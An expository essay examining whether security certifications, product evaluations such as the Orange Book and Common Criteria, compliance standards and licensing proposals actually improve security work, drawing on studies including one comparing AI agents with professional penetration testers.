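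Bug bounties save companies money partly by moving the risk to the hackers. Suppose ten people each spend 40 hours on a system with one flaw, and the company pays $2,000 to whoever reports it first. The winner earns $50 an hour and the others earn nothing. The company has bought 400 hours of work for $5 an hour. Slayton, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise*, cite earlier work by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens, who argued that bounties turn hackers into gig workers with precarious incomes. Ellis has since pointed to a danger for companies as well, because attackers can target the bounty programmes themselves. A collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker.

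Bounties also leave large parts of a tester's job undone. They don't pay anyone for checking a system thoroughly and finding nothing, yet a client may need that check before it puts the system into use. A CHECK team must test for every obvious vulnerability within the agreed scope, while bounty hunters can look only where they expect to find something. If a bounty produces few reports, the system might be secure, or the reward might have been too small to attract skilled testers.

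Secret work can't be opened to the public either. A government cannot invite the public to attack a classified network. A bank that wants to test how its staff react to an intruder has to keep the exercise secret from them for months, and needs to know who the testers are and that they are insured. It also needs the testers to stay afterwards, remove any malicious software they installed and go through the attack with the defenders.

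A bounty also requires a rule for what counts as a flaw, and much of the harm people suffer through technology involves no flaw in the software. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had worked at @stake, told a security conference in 2019 that most of this harm came from abuse, which he defined as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". When someone uses a messaging service to harass a former partner, the software is working as its engineers intended. A hacker has no broken code to report, and the company would have to decide what counts as harmful before it could offer to pay for examples.

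## Do credentials pick out people who do better security work?

A bounty hunter who reports a real flaw has already done the work. Most employers have to choose people before they see any work, and many rely on credentials to predict who will do it well. That practice rests on three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Selection: certificate holders do better work than other people | Both groups do the same task, and judges who don't know who holds a certificate mark the results |
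| Training: preparing for the exam makes people better at the job | Tests of the same people before and after, ideally with a lottery to decide who studies first |
| Outcome: organisations that hire certificate holders suffer less harm | Breach records from similar organisations, with the dates when they hired certified staff |

One of these can be true while the others are false. In Spence's theory, an exam can perfectly sort able workers from less able ones while teaching them nothing. A good course might improve everyone who takes it, but their employers could still suffer breaches if managers ignored their advice.

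### Good people who never sit the exam

Suppose 100 people apply for a security job and 20 of them are competent. All 100 sit an exam, which 90% of the competent applicants and 30% of the others pass. So 18 competent people and 24 others pass, which means 43% of those who pass are competent. An employer who picks at random from this group is more than twice as likely to choose a competent person as one who picks at random from all the applicants, and the exam excludes only two of the competent applicants.

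In practice, employers seldom examine applicants themselves. They look for people who already hold the certificate, and some good people will never have sat the exam. The certificate becomes a much poorer guide if only half of the competent applicants have sat it, while all the others have:

| | Everyone sits the exam | Half of the competent sit it |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people who pass | 18 | 9 |
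| Others who pass | 24 | 24 |
| Total passes | 42 | 33 |
| Competent share of passes | 43% | 27% |
| Competent people lost | 2 | 11 |

If the exam were just as accurate but only a third of the competent applicants had sat it, six of them would hold the certificate, along with the same 24 others. Only 20% of certificate holders would then be competent, so the employer would do as well by ignoring the certificate and choosing applicants at random.

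The example assumes that competent people are the ones who skip the exam. Spence's theory implies the opposite, because able people find the exam easier and so have more reason to take it. Both probably happen in security. A skilled graduate with no contacts has good reason to get a certificate, while a self-taught tester who has published security flaws they found may not need one. A study that looked only at people who took the exam would miss the ten competent people in this example who didn't.

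### What nobody has measured about the main exams

The pass rates of 90% and 30% are invented. To find the real ones, researchers would have to compare exam results with an independent measure of job performance. In 2020, Sherman and colleagues wrote that they knew of no scientific study of the properties of the CISSP, Security+, CEH, OSCP, CASP+ or GIAC exams. Independent researchers do not appear to have published one since. Exam bodies hold a lot of data on how candidates answer each question, but this mostly shows whether candidates who do well on some questions also do well on the others.

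Sherman's team had its own test to promote, though anyone who knew of such a study could have contradicted them. Their experience also suggests why studies are scarce. In 2014 they expected that it would not be difficult to write 25 multiple-choice questions on the core ideas of security, but six years later they were still checking two draft tests. They had to show that experts agreed the questions measured the right ideas and that the results were statistically consistent. They also asked students to reason aloud, to check whether those who chose the right answer did so for the right reason.

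One of their scenarios illustrates how a candidate could memorise the definition of impersonation without understanding when to suspect it. Bob gets an email from his manager, Alice, who is abroad to present a new product. The email says the airline has lost her luggage and asks him to send the technical specifications. Some students thought Bob should just email them, without considering that somebody might be impersonating Alice or reading her email.

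Sherman and colleagues call the CISSP, Security+ and CEH exams mostly "informational, not conceptual". Security is hard to test with multiple-choice questions because the right answer often depends on details such as what the attacker can already do. Two answers can be defensible if a question leaves out some of these details, but including them all can make the right answer obvious. Many employers told the team they wanted a test to help them decide whom to hire, but the team had designed its own tests to compare teaching methods and had not checked whether they worked for hiring.

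### Ten testers on one network

The most direct evidence on certificates and performance comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study with a different purpose. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend up to ten working hours attacking a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals also reported which certificates they held and which flaws they had published.

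Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. For example, several testers found a server controller that still had its factory password. That finding was worth 14 points, with 8 for being a critical flaw, 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation.

| Place | Score | Certificates include | Most serious published flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111.4 | OSEP, OSWA, OSWP | Critical |
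| 2 | 90.0 | None listed | High |
| 3 | 85.8 | GCIP, GICSP, GWAPT | Critical |
| 4 | 68.4 | OSCP, CBBH, CPTS | Critical |
| 5 | 65.0 | OSCP | Medium |
| 6 | 53.0 | CRTO | None listed |
| 7 | 48.0 | OSWE, AWS Security Specialty | Critical |
| 8 | 39.0 | CRTO | None public |
| 9 | 26.4 | OSCP | Critical |
| 10 | 25.4 | OSCP, PenTest+ | None listed |

Certificates beginning with "OS" come from OffSec, and those beginning with "G" come from GIAC. At least four people held the OSCP, and they finished fourth, fifth, ninth and last. The best of them scored more than two and a half times as much as the worst. An employer who knew only that a tester had the OSCP could have predicted little about their score, even though the OSCP is a practical exam in the same kind of work. The winner held several other OffSec certificates, while the runner-up had none listed.

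A record of published flaws fits the results somewhat better. Seven of the ten testers had one, including all of the top five. If published flaws were unrelated to performance, the top five would all have a record about one time in twelve. The testers' self-ratings also fit the results. The four who rated their overall hacking skill at 8 out of 10 averaged 84 points, and the other six, who chose 6 or 7, averaged 46.

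None of this is strong evidence. Some patterns will appear by chance among ten people, and Lin and colleagues warn that their sample was too small for statistical tests. Nearly everyone held a certificate, so the study can't compare holders with non-holders. The ranking also depends on the scoring, which gave technical difficulty more weight than an ordinary client would. On severity alone, the person in third place would have won, with 64 points to the winner's 44. The winner had also studied the network's public side before the official start. Still, results this far apart would be surprising if the OSCP guaranteed a narrow range of ability.

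### Students against professionals

Some credentials require work experience as well as an exam, such as the CISSP, which requires five years. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared 19 security professionals with 19 master's students who had studied security for three or four years and with 35 computer science students who had no security training. The professionals who described their careers had a median of six years in the field, and none had specialised in security at university.

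Everyone read short descriptions of 30 software flaws and had 90 minutes to rate them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method for judging how serious a flaw is. It consists of seven questions about each flaw, such as whether an attack works only if a user does something, and how much confidential data it would expose. The researchers compared the answers with those of the committee that maintains the method.

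| | Untrained students | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about whether a user must act | 45% | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong about whether the attack is complex | 47% | 35% | 35% |
| Average error on loss of confidentiality (0–2) | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average error on loss of availability (0–2) | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The questions in the first two rows have only two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time. People who knew about security did better than people who did not, but the professionals clearly beat the security students on only one of the seven questions, the one about users. The professionals and the students both felt sure of about half of their ratings.

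Each year of experience reduced the odds of a mistake (the ratio of wrong answers to right ones) by about 14% on the question about users and 20% on a question about the access an attacker needs. Over five years, a 14% annual reduction would roughly halve the odds. Experience had no clear effect on the other five questions. Professionals who said they knew more about attack techniques made fewer mistakes about how an attack would reach its target and how complex it would be. These figures come from only 13 people, but they suggest that experience in security can improve some judgments without improving others.

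The task was new to everyone, and Allodi and colleagues point out that experts in other fields also lose much of their advantage when their usual methods do not apply. The professionals might have done better with a familiar system. The students came from two universities, so some of the gap between them could reflect the universities rather than the security training. Above all, the study recorded education and experience but not certificates, so while it casts doubt on years of service as a general measure of skill, it does not directly test the CISSP or any other exam.

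Other experiments that Allodi and colleagues review had mixed results. When Edmundson and colleagues (2013) asked people to find flaws in code, education made no measurable difference, and those with more years in security found fewer flaws. But in a study of cryptographic software, programmers with a security background wrote safer code, though it was less safe than they believed.

### Does studying for the exam help?

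Most people who hold certificates think so. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 1,533 security professionals in six countries who all held at least one vendor-neutral certificate. Many reported that certification had improved their technical knowledge and job performance. They may be right, but people who have spent months studying and hundreds of dollars on an exam have reason to think it was worthwhile. They also gained experience during those months, and ISC2 did not survey people without certificates, who might have reported improving just as much.

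Allodi's experiment offers slightly better evidence that security can be taught. Students with security training misjudged an attack's complexity 35% of the time, compared with 47% for those without. But their training was several years of a degree, whereas a candidate might prepare for an exam in a few weeks. A candidate who learns the syllabus thoroughly may also be unprepared for the job if the syllabus leaves out what the job requires.

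A large employer could settle the question fairly cheaply. The Air Force, for example, could have drawn lots for the early places on its Security+ course in Mississippi, given everyone the same practical task a few months later, and compared those who had taken the course with those still waiting. The lottery would have made the two groups similar in talent and experience, so any difference in their work would probably have come from the course.

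### Do certified staff prevent breaches?

A few researchers have tried to link the qualifications of security staff to security outcomes at their employers. *Examining the Level of Educational Factors on Reducing Data Security Breaches* (Ukpere and Brown, 2018) reports a survey sent to 434 information security managers in Illinois, of whom 101 replied. Managers with more certificates reported fewer breaches at their organisations, as did those with more formal education, more training courses or more years of experience.

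Ukpere and Brown correlated each of these with breaches separately. A manager with four certificates has probably also worked in security longer than a manager with one, so the certificates might have no effect of their own. Wealthy companies can afford both better-qualified managers and better defences. The managers also reported on their own organisations, and those proud of their qualifications may be reluctant to admit many breaches.

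Timing can reverse the result of such studies. Companies often spend more on security after a breach, and may hire certified staff. Anyone who then compares companies could find more certificates where there have been more breaches, even if the certificates help.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues ran into this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which used a survey of 993 Israeli firms. The survey asked which of 20 precautions, such as two-factor authentication, each firm used and whether it had handled an attack in the past year. After controlling for size, industry and internet use, they found each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an attack.

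To get round this, they looked for differences in precautions that recent attacks had not caused. The government had issued guidance on cyber defence in 2017, at least two years before the attacks in the survey. Firms that had fully followed it used 15.8 precautions on average, compared with 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had handled an attack, compared with 49%. Dividing the 7-point gap in attacks by the 1.1 extra precautions gives an estimated reduction of about 6 percentage points per precaution, or 4.7 with the same allowances for size, industry and internet use. These estimates suggest that precautions prevent attacks, whereas the earlier comparison had seemed to show that they invite them.

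The new estimate is uncertain. If precautions made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 9% of the time. The method also assumes that firms that followed the guidance were safer only because of their precautions. Gandal and colleagues see these firms as more vigilant, and a vigilant firm might also hire better staff. A study of credentials would have to separate the effect of staff from that of precautions.

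*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found that companies whose chief executive had IT expertise reported fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017. Expertise is not the same as a certificate, and only breaches that somebody notices get reported. Skilled staff can therefore make an employer's record look worse by noticing more breaches. For example, a careless company might suffer ten breaches and report the three it notices, while a better one suffers five and reports the four it notices.

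The US Defense Department was well placed to do such a study because its commands certified their people at different times over seven years. Researchers could have checked whether intrusions fell in each command after its staff were certified. The progress figures Bieber presented show how many people were certified, not how many intrusions occurred.

### Why pay and popularity prove little

Sellers of certificates often point to salaries. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Careers Are Expanding, but Skills Must Be Proven* (2026) gives median pay from $95,200 for SSCP holders to more than $140,000 for holders of its best-paid certificates. A NIST information sheet lists pay premiums of 10% for an intermediate certificate such as Security+, 26% for an advanced one such as the CISSP, and at least 45% for an expert one such as the CISM.

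Much of this could be pay for experience. Suppose salaries rise 4% with each year in the field, and the average CISSP holder has five more years than the average person without a certificate. The holder would then earn 22% more, most of the 26% gap, even if the certificate had no effect on pay. The CISM is for managers, who generally earn more than the people they manage. ISC2 itself notes that pay depends on experience and role as well as the certificate.

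Even if a pay premium remained after researchers allowed for all this, it would not prove that certified people are more competent. If a government contract requires a CISSP, the contractor will pay extra for someone who has one, whether or not that person is good at the work.

Employers' preferences are similarly weak evidence. In half of the adverts that Ullah and colleagues collected, employers expected some kind of certificate, which shows that many employers believe in certificates or have to ask for them. But a company that rejects everyone without a certificate never sees how well those people would have done the job. If its certified staff do well, it may credit the certificate, though the people it turned away might have done just as well.

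In an appendix, Lin and colleagues describe certificates as reliable signs of competence because employers prefer certified people and pay them more. They cite a survey in which 97% of IT decision-makers said that certified staff added value. But they had better evidence from directly scoring the work of ten testers, and those scores give little support to the claim that certificates reliably indicate competence.

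### When an AI model can pass the exam

Language models can now answer many certification questions as well as a qualified person. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from websites where people share exam material. They set the human standard at 80%, a typical pass mark, but did not test any people.

| Subject | Questions | Result |
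|---|---|---|
| Cisco networking and security | 200 | Top models reached 80% or more |
| Security concepts for industrial systems (Fortinet) | 43 | Many top models reached 80% |
| ISA/IEC 62443, a standard for industrial security | 53 | One model passed, with 81% |
| Fortinet's security products | 141 | Best score 62.4% |

The only passing score on the industrial standard, 81%, was 43 correct answers out of 53, and 42 would have failed. The models all dated from 2025 or earlier and had to answer without manuals. Current models with access to the documentation would probably do much better on the two subjects at the bottom of the table.

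These models did worst on the narrowest material, although Wilensky thought narrow knowledge was easy to program. Keppler and colleagues suggest the models did poorly there because the web has plenty about general security but little about formal standards or one company's products. An exam body could therefore make its questions harder for models by asking about obscure settings, but a competent engineer would look those up.

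The questions came from websites, so a model may have seen some of them during training. Human candidates can also find these websites and memorise the answers. In either case, a high score may reflect only a good memory.

AI most undermines exams that people take without close supervision. In the earlier example, suppose that all 100 applicants secretly use a model that gets 90% of them through. Then 18 competent people and 72 others pass. 20% of those who pass are competent, the same share as among the applicants, so an employer would learn nothing about competence from the certificate. Supervision prevents this, and a supervised pass still shows that a person knows the material. But that knowledge is less useful to an employer whose staff can get the same answers from a model in seconds.

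AI models also allow an unusual check on whether a test predicts real work, because researchers can give the same model different tools and tasks. Lin and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with two software systems for planning and carrying out attacks, their own ARTEMIS and the existing CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent.

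That gap barely showed on the puzzles. ARTEMIS helped the model plan, take notes and keep working for hours, which matters far more on a network of 8,000 machines than on a short puzzle. Lin and colleagues tried each combination on the network only once, and results from language models may not apply to people. Still, a practical exam with a handful of separate computers could miss the same abilities in people, so it needs checking against real work as much as a multiple-choice exam does.

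Another version of ARTEMIS, which used several models, finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Both versions reported more false flaws than the professionals did. Only 55% of the GPT-5 version's findings were valid, whereas eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the reply "200 OK" and reported that it had logged in, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed this at once.

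Employers whose testers work with such systems need people who can catch these mistakes. Examiners could measure this skill directly by giving candidates a batch of AI-written reports and access to the tested system, then asking which reported flaws are real. Work on exams in which people perform security tasks is at an early stage. A NIST working group's discussion paper on such exams is explicitly exploratory and makes no policy recommendations.

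## Did certification narrow who does security work and what it covers?

Critics say certification keeps capable people out of the security profession if they cannot pay for an exam or show the right work history. They also say it leads the people who get in to neglect whatever the exams and standards leave out.

### Who gets in

Certificates are hardest to afford for people who do not yet have a security job. Someone who takes home $15 an hour must work 50 hours to pay the $749 fee for the CISSP exam, and about eight more hours each year to pay for keeping the certificate. People already in the field may pay nothing, because employers such as the US Defense Department cover the cost for their staff.

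Experience requirements can delay people's entry to the field, especially when employers apply them to first jobs. But the CISSP's five-year requirement is fairly favorable to people without degrees, because a degree replaces only one of those years. Someone who finds a security job at 18, which is difficult, can become a CISSP at 23, whereas someone who first spends four years at university must usually wait until 26.

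Defenders of certificates say they help people with no degree or connections get hired. Whether they do depends on what the employer required before. An employer who used to insist on a degree and now accepts a certificate instead will consider more people. One who required neither and now requires a certificate will consider fewer, and one who now requires both will consider fewer still. The Defense Department tightened its requirements in 2004, when it began demanding certificates from people who had been doing the work without them, and loosened them in 2023, when it began accepting degrees and training courses as alternatives.

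The field was once more open than any of these rules would allow. Robert Johnston had neither a degree nor a certificate when he managed security for an insurance company, although few such jobs existed then.

Nobody has a good count of the people whom certification has kept out. The Defense Department did not track who did its security work when its certification rule began, so researchers cannot compare its security staff before and after. Exam bodies mostly survey people who already work in security, so they miss anyone who chose another career because of the fees. To find out whether certificates have made the field less diverse, researchers would have to record the sex, ethnicity, schooling and income of applicants, then compare employers that require a certificate with similar ones that do not.

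The argument that certification narrowed security work is therefore convincing for particular rules, such as asking beginners for a certificate that takes five years to earn, but unproven for the occupation as a whole. Most people in computing still work without any certificate or licence.

### Harm that needs no software flaw

In a 2019 talk about abuse, the harmful use of technology that is working as designed, Alex Stamos also criticized the security profession. He showed a triangle with "InfoSec" in the small tip and "Abuse" in the large base, and told the audience that everyone in the room had spent their lives on the tip.

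Goerzen and Coleman illustrate the point with the attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The gunman, who killed 51 people, broadcast the first 17 minutes on Facebook. He posted the link on another site with spaces in it so that viewers had to piece the address together by hand. Clicking a working link could have shown Facebook where they were coming from. None of this required a flaw in Facebook's code, so a penetration tester would have had nothing to report.

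The triangle was an illustration, and Goerzen and Coleman report no measurements to support it. Still, far more people have probably suffered from online harassment than from an attack on a server, and few security exams cover harassment in much depth.

Certification is harder to blame for this, because the hackers who posted on Bugtraq in the 1990s also looked for flaws in software, and they had no certificates. Goerzen and Coleman put more emphasis on money. Platforms funded by advertising want people to share as much as possible, and they don't pay their security staff to question that. Exams probably reinforce the pattern, because a job-task analysis gives little weight to work that practitioners seldom do.

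One argument for keeping the definition narrow is that examiners can mark an answer about a software flaw right or wrong, while abuse often calls for political judgments that an exam could hardly fail a candidate for. After the Christchurch attack, people argued over whether Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, should drop the forum where the gunman had posted his link. The security researcher Patrick Gray thought it should. Stamos hesitated, and wanted companies to first adopt standards for judging the intention behind content.

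### Testing products against the Orange Book

Product certification offers better evidence of narrowing than the certification of people. Anyone can look up which products are certified, and researchers often publish the flaws they find in those products, but nobody keeps a public list of certified people's mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because people can keep learning after an exam.

The first important scheme came from the same worry as Willis Ware's report, how to keep military secrets on a shared computer. In August 1983 the US government published criteria for judging computer systems, known as the Orange Book for the colour of their cover. Lipner, who reviewed the drafts and later ran Microsoft's programme for developing secure software, tells its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

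The table's requirements roughly follow the summary in Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), and its totals come from Lipner's yearly figures. The totals count a product again each time a new version passed.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for unevaluated products | – |
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, and a log of what users do | 32 |
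| B1 | Labels such as "Secret", which the system enforces whatever a file's owner wants | 28 |
| B2 | A search for hidden ways to leak data, and severe penetration testing | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamper-resistant core, with formal analysis and testing | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The government expected manufacturers to start at C2 and work their way up. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the classes above it, but only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or higher. Commercial customers did not want compulsory labels, and an email system built around them proved almost unusable in a military experiment. In 1990 Digital Equipment, a large computer manufacturer, cancelled its high-security system because too few customers wanted it.

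By then the government had lowered its goal to C2, a class meant as the first step. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of evaluations did rise.

Manufacturers learned to build for the evaluators. The Orange Book asked for little documentation for C2 and B1 ratings, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents for those ratings too. Companies hired people to write them, and according to Lipner the documents served to satisfy the evaluators rather than guide the programmers.

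The criteria did sometimes expose a real difference between products. IBM expected its security program RACF to earn a C2 rating, but in 1984 RACF got only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the computer down too much. A rival product, ACF2, included it and earned C2.

A rating could also cover much less than a buyer might suppose. Schneier pointed out in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (2001) that Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and no removable disks, which was not how most offices used it. The internet pioneer Steve Crocker recalled in a mailing list post, *from whence cometh ">" ?* (2025), that the criteria concerned only leaks of information, not whether a system crashed or gave correct results.

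Lipner writes that the work of people who published software flaws in the late 1990s showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others, though he gives no figures. Most large manufacturers added the features that the C2 rating required, and these are now common, but the manufacturers might have added them anyway. Lipner concludes that the scheme appears to have done more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into years of work on features that customers never used.

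### When the manufacturer chooses the laboratory

At the end of the 1990s the United States and its allies replaced their separate schemes with the Common Criteria. Under this system a manufacturer has a product tested against a protection profile, a list of security requirements for one type of product, such as a smartcard. Tests range in thoroughness from level 1, which requires basic checks that the functions work, to level 7, which requires a mathematically verified design.

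Unlike the Orange Book, the profiles let different customers define security differently. They also let companies write requirements that their own products could easily meet. Anderson describes manufacturers who had the start-up code evaluated but not most of the operating system. The profiles left out administrative procedures, and therefore most questions about whether people could use a product safely. Fax machines earned certificates, but a certificate did not mean that the machine encrypted faxes.

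NSA staff evaluated products under the Orange Book at public expense. Under the Common Criteria, as in an earlier European scheme, the manufacturer usually chooses and pays a private laboratory. Anderson reports that manufacturers looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. In the European scheme, a laboratory could in theory lose its licence for lax evaluations, but none ever lost one. An evaluation in Germany cost perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary, where the tests were easier.

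Certification also kept companies out of the market. Anderson estimates that a new firm selling devices that protect cryptographic keys would need several million euros and several years to get certified, which he calls a moat around established firms. Jackson (2007) reports in *The Common Criteria* on a study of 860 evaluations between 1984 and 2005. Only 30% of manufacturers had ever put more than one product through evaluation, and 49% appeared to have dropped out since 2002, even after allowing for mergers and bankruptcies. Some may have left because their customers did not value the certificate, but the cost would have been hardest on small firms.

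GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reports that manufacturers, laboratories and government agencies involved in the American scheme credited it with finding and correcting flaws and improving how companies developed products. But nobody had measured whether it worked. In 2014 the American authorities decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Britain withdrew from the Common Criteria in 2019.

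### How certified products fared

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, made at least part of the measurement that the American scheme had lacked. They wrote a program that collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and looked for each product in the US government's database of known software flaws. It found listed flaws for 362 of the products, about 7%.

That figure is a minimum, because the program could match only 684 of the products to database entries. More than half of those 684 had at least one known flaw, but this higher share probably overstates the problem, since many products are in the database only because somebody found a flaw in them. The researchers left smartcards out of the analysis because their manufacturers seldom use the database to report flaws.

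Of the flaws found, 59% became public after the product was certified, and the other 41% were already public by then. One manufacturer took three years after certification to issue an official update for three flaws that had been known beforehand. Another responded to a flaw by changing the manual so that customers would leave the vulnerable feature switched off.

Products evaluated more thoroughly tended to have milder flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between evaluation level and number of flaws was −0.02, and the correlation between level and average severity was −0.28. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and −1 here would mean that a higher level always came with fewer or milder flaws. Stricter testing may have caught the worst mistakes, but companies that pay for a high level may also be more careful to begin with or make simpler products.

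The study compared certified products with one another, so it can't show whether they were safer than uncertified ones. The most common kinds of flaw in the certified products were much the same as in open-source software. At most, the results suggest that certification may make flaws less severe. They give little reason to treat a certificate as a sign that a product has no flaws.

Manufacturers could also use a certificate's scope to excuse a flaw. Several argued that a newly discovered weakness lay outside what the laboratory had evaluated, and gave their reasons in reports that the public cannot see. Janovsky and colleagues also cite an analysis of a version of Windows that was certified at level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

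In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker calls security standards and testing "at best a partial success", though still the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found. He sees their failures as in some ways a story of politics and policy, and thinks they may reveal a lot about how AI standards will succeed and fail.

Microsoft brought Baker together with experts from seven other fields, including aviation and medicine. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that they agreed early choices about testing are hard to undo. Such choices, in Baker's phrase, carry the "DNA" of their time. The Orange Book, for example, built a military concern with secrecy into its definition of a secure computer, and the United States took three decades to abandon broad evaluations of operating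 systems.

Microsoft wants testers to examine whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. It sells AI systems and has a stake in how governments test them, but the history supports this conclusion. A language model that behaves well in isolation could still do harm once a company connects it to customers' email, much as buyers could learn little from Windows NT's rating about a computer on a network.

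### Working to the checklist

Critics say that compliance, or satisfying auditors that an organisation follows a standard, has displaced the work of keeping attackers out. In *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), six researchers went line by line through American standards for tax records, payment cards and the electricity grid, noting anything that could leave a fully compliant organisation exposed. They listed 148 problems, such as vague deadlines and duties not clearly assigned to anyone.

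The researchers then showed 49 of the problems to four people who worked with the standards. These experts had seen 36 of them in practice, thought another 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers had favoured the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so the experts might have confirmed a smaller share of the full list. But the four had little reason to exaggerate, since their jobs depended on the standards.

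All four had also seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists, which NIST says was never the purpose of such programmes. One organisation in the study had a tenth of its workforce working only on compliance. Others tidied up before an audit and then neglected security until the next one.

Critics often cite the American retailer Target, which auditors certified under the payment-card standard in September 2013, two months before a huge theft of data. One case shows only that certified companies can be breached. Anderson writes that almost all large breaches happen at companies certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security. This does not show that the certificate is useless, because large companies are more likely both to buy one and to have a large breach.

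The best defence of compliance is that a checked minimum is better than none. In *Does IT compliance mean good cybersecurity* (Lynch, 2018), a security company executive called the government's standards a great step towards good security, but said that anyone still relying on the checklists should have moved well past them. Gandal and colleagues' survey of Israeli firms offers some support, because it suggested that each additional precaution reduced the chance of an attack. Most of the gain from a checklist probably goes to organisations that would otherwise have neglected the basics.

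Organisations also don't necessarily stop at the minimum the rules require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 security professionals in essential services such as healthcare and finance. Of these, 37 said their organisations did more than the rules required, for example by adding a second step to logins. Only 10 thought compliance was enough even for basic security. The researchers found many respondents through personal contacts and professional networks, so the respondents may be more conscientious than most. Some organisations had also acted only after an attack.

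A minimum standard helps only if somebody checks that sellers meet it. Anderson describes a study of Trust-e, which sold websites a seal of approval. Sites with the seal were more likely than others to try to install malicious software on visitors' computers. The seal was cheap and easy to get, so it attracted weak companies, while well-known brands didn't bother with it. Akerlof's market would need a standard that keeps the worst sellers out, but this seal helped them advertise.

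Outsiders can criticise a standard when it is written down. The 2020 study found 148 problems in the three standards because they were public, and one of its findings led to a change in the payment-card rules. Without a shared list of controls, it would be harder to tell whether a company had omitted something basic or faced an unusually skilled attacker. The evidence supports the claims that organisations and auditors often work to the checklist and that an organisation can get a perfect score and still have serious gaps, but it does not show that organisations would be safer without standards.

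Some insurers now rely on a more direct check by a company called Bitsight, which scans the internet and rates businesses partly by how many of their servers lack the latest updates. Anderson thinks this has brought more honesty than most official schemes. But it has also made some companies less willing to sponsor hacking competitions for schools. These competitions require deliberately vulnerable computers for the pupils to attack, and if Bitsight's scanner finds one, the sponsor's rating can fall by more than 10%.

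## Why is security work certified but seldom licensed?

Some employers turn away security workers who have no certificate, but a licensing law would make it illegal to do the work without a licence. American senators proposed such a law in 2009, and Singapore began licensing some kinds of security firm in 2022. In 2023, a law professor proposed licences for the engineers who build AI.

### The 2009 Senate bill

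In April 2009 Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced a bill to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. Its original text, which the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2009* (2009) shows with later deletions marked, would have given the Commerce Department a year to set up a national programme of licensing, certification and periodic recertification. Three years after the bill became law, providing security services to a federal agency without a licence would have been illegal. The same rule would have covered any network the president designated as critical, which could have included privately owned ones such as those that run the electricity grid.

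The bill's sponsors feared that an attack on one network could hurt far more people than just its owner. The bill cited a former intelligence chief, who had told President Bush that a massive computer attack on one American bank could do ten times the economic damage of the attack on the World Trade Center. Washington Technology's *Mandatory cyber certification* (2009) pointed out that the government had no standard preparation for the people who defended its computers, though few people would send out police officers or soldiers untrained. An article in Infosecurity Magazine later made a similar case about connected cars and medical devices, and predicted that licences would become mandatory because people's lives would depend on security.

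These arguments show that bad security can be dangerous, but not that a licensing exam would improve it. The best evidence offered came from the Defense Department, where studies by a couple of offices had found that security seemed to improve as more staff gained certificates, according to Washington Technology. The article gave no figures, and a well-run office might have both better security and more certified staff.

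Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, wanted a demanding exam that tested people in realistic operations, as airline pilots are tested. He wanted it run by an independent organisation that sold no training or anything else. This would have avoided the conflict of interest that arises when an exam body sells training for its own exam. Paller was arguing against letting his own employer run the exam, although SANS could still have profited from preparing candidates.

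Much of the opposition to licensing came from people connected with the existing certificates. Lynn McNulty of ISC2 said people were asking who would need a licence, who would issue it and who would be liable for mistakes. Dan Liutikas of CompTIA argued government exams would change more slowly than commercial ones. Friedman expected practitioners to press for licensing, but a government licence might have taken away these exam bodies' customers. The questions McNulty reported were still good ones. The government had no job category for its own security staff, whom it classed as IT specialists, managers or program analysts, so it would have struggled to say who needed a licence.

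Another obstacle to licensing was American legal tradition, in which the states license doctors and lawyers. When the Defense Department designed its own rule, its legal representative said that licensing was not a federal function and advised it to use certificates instead.

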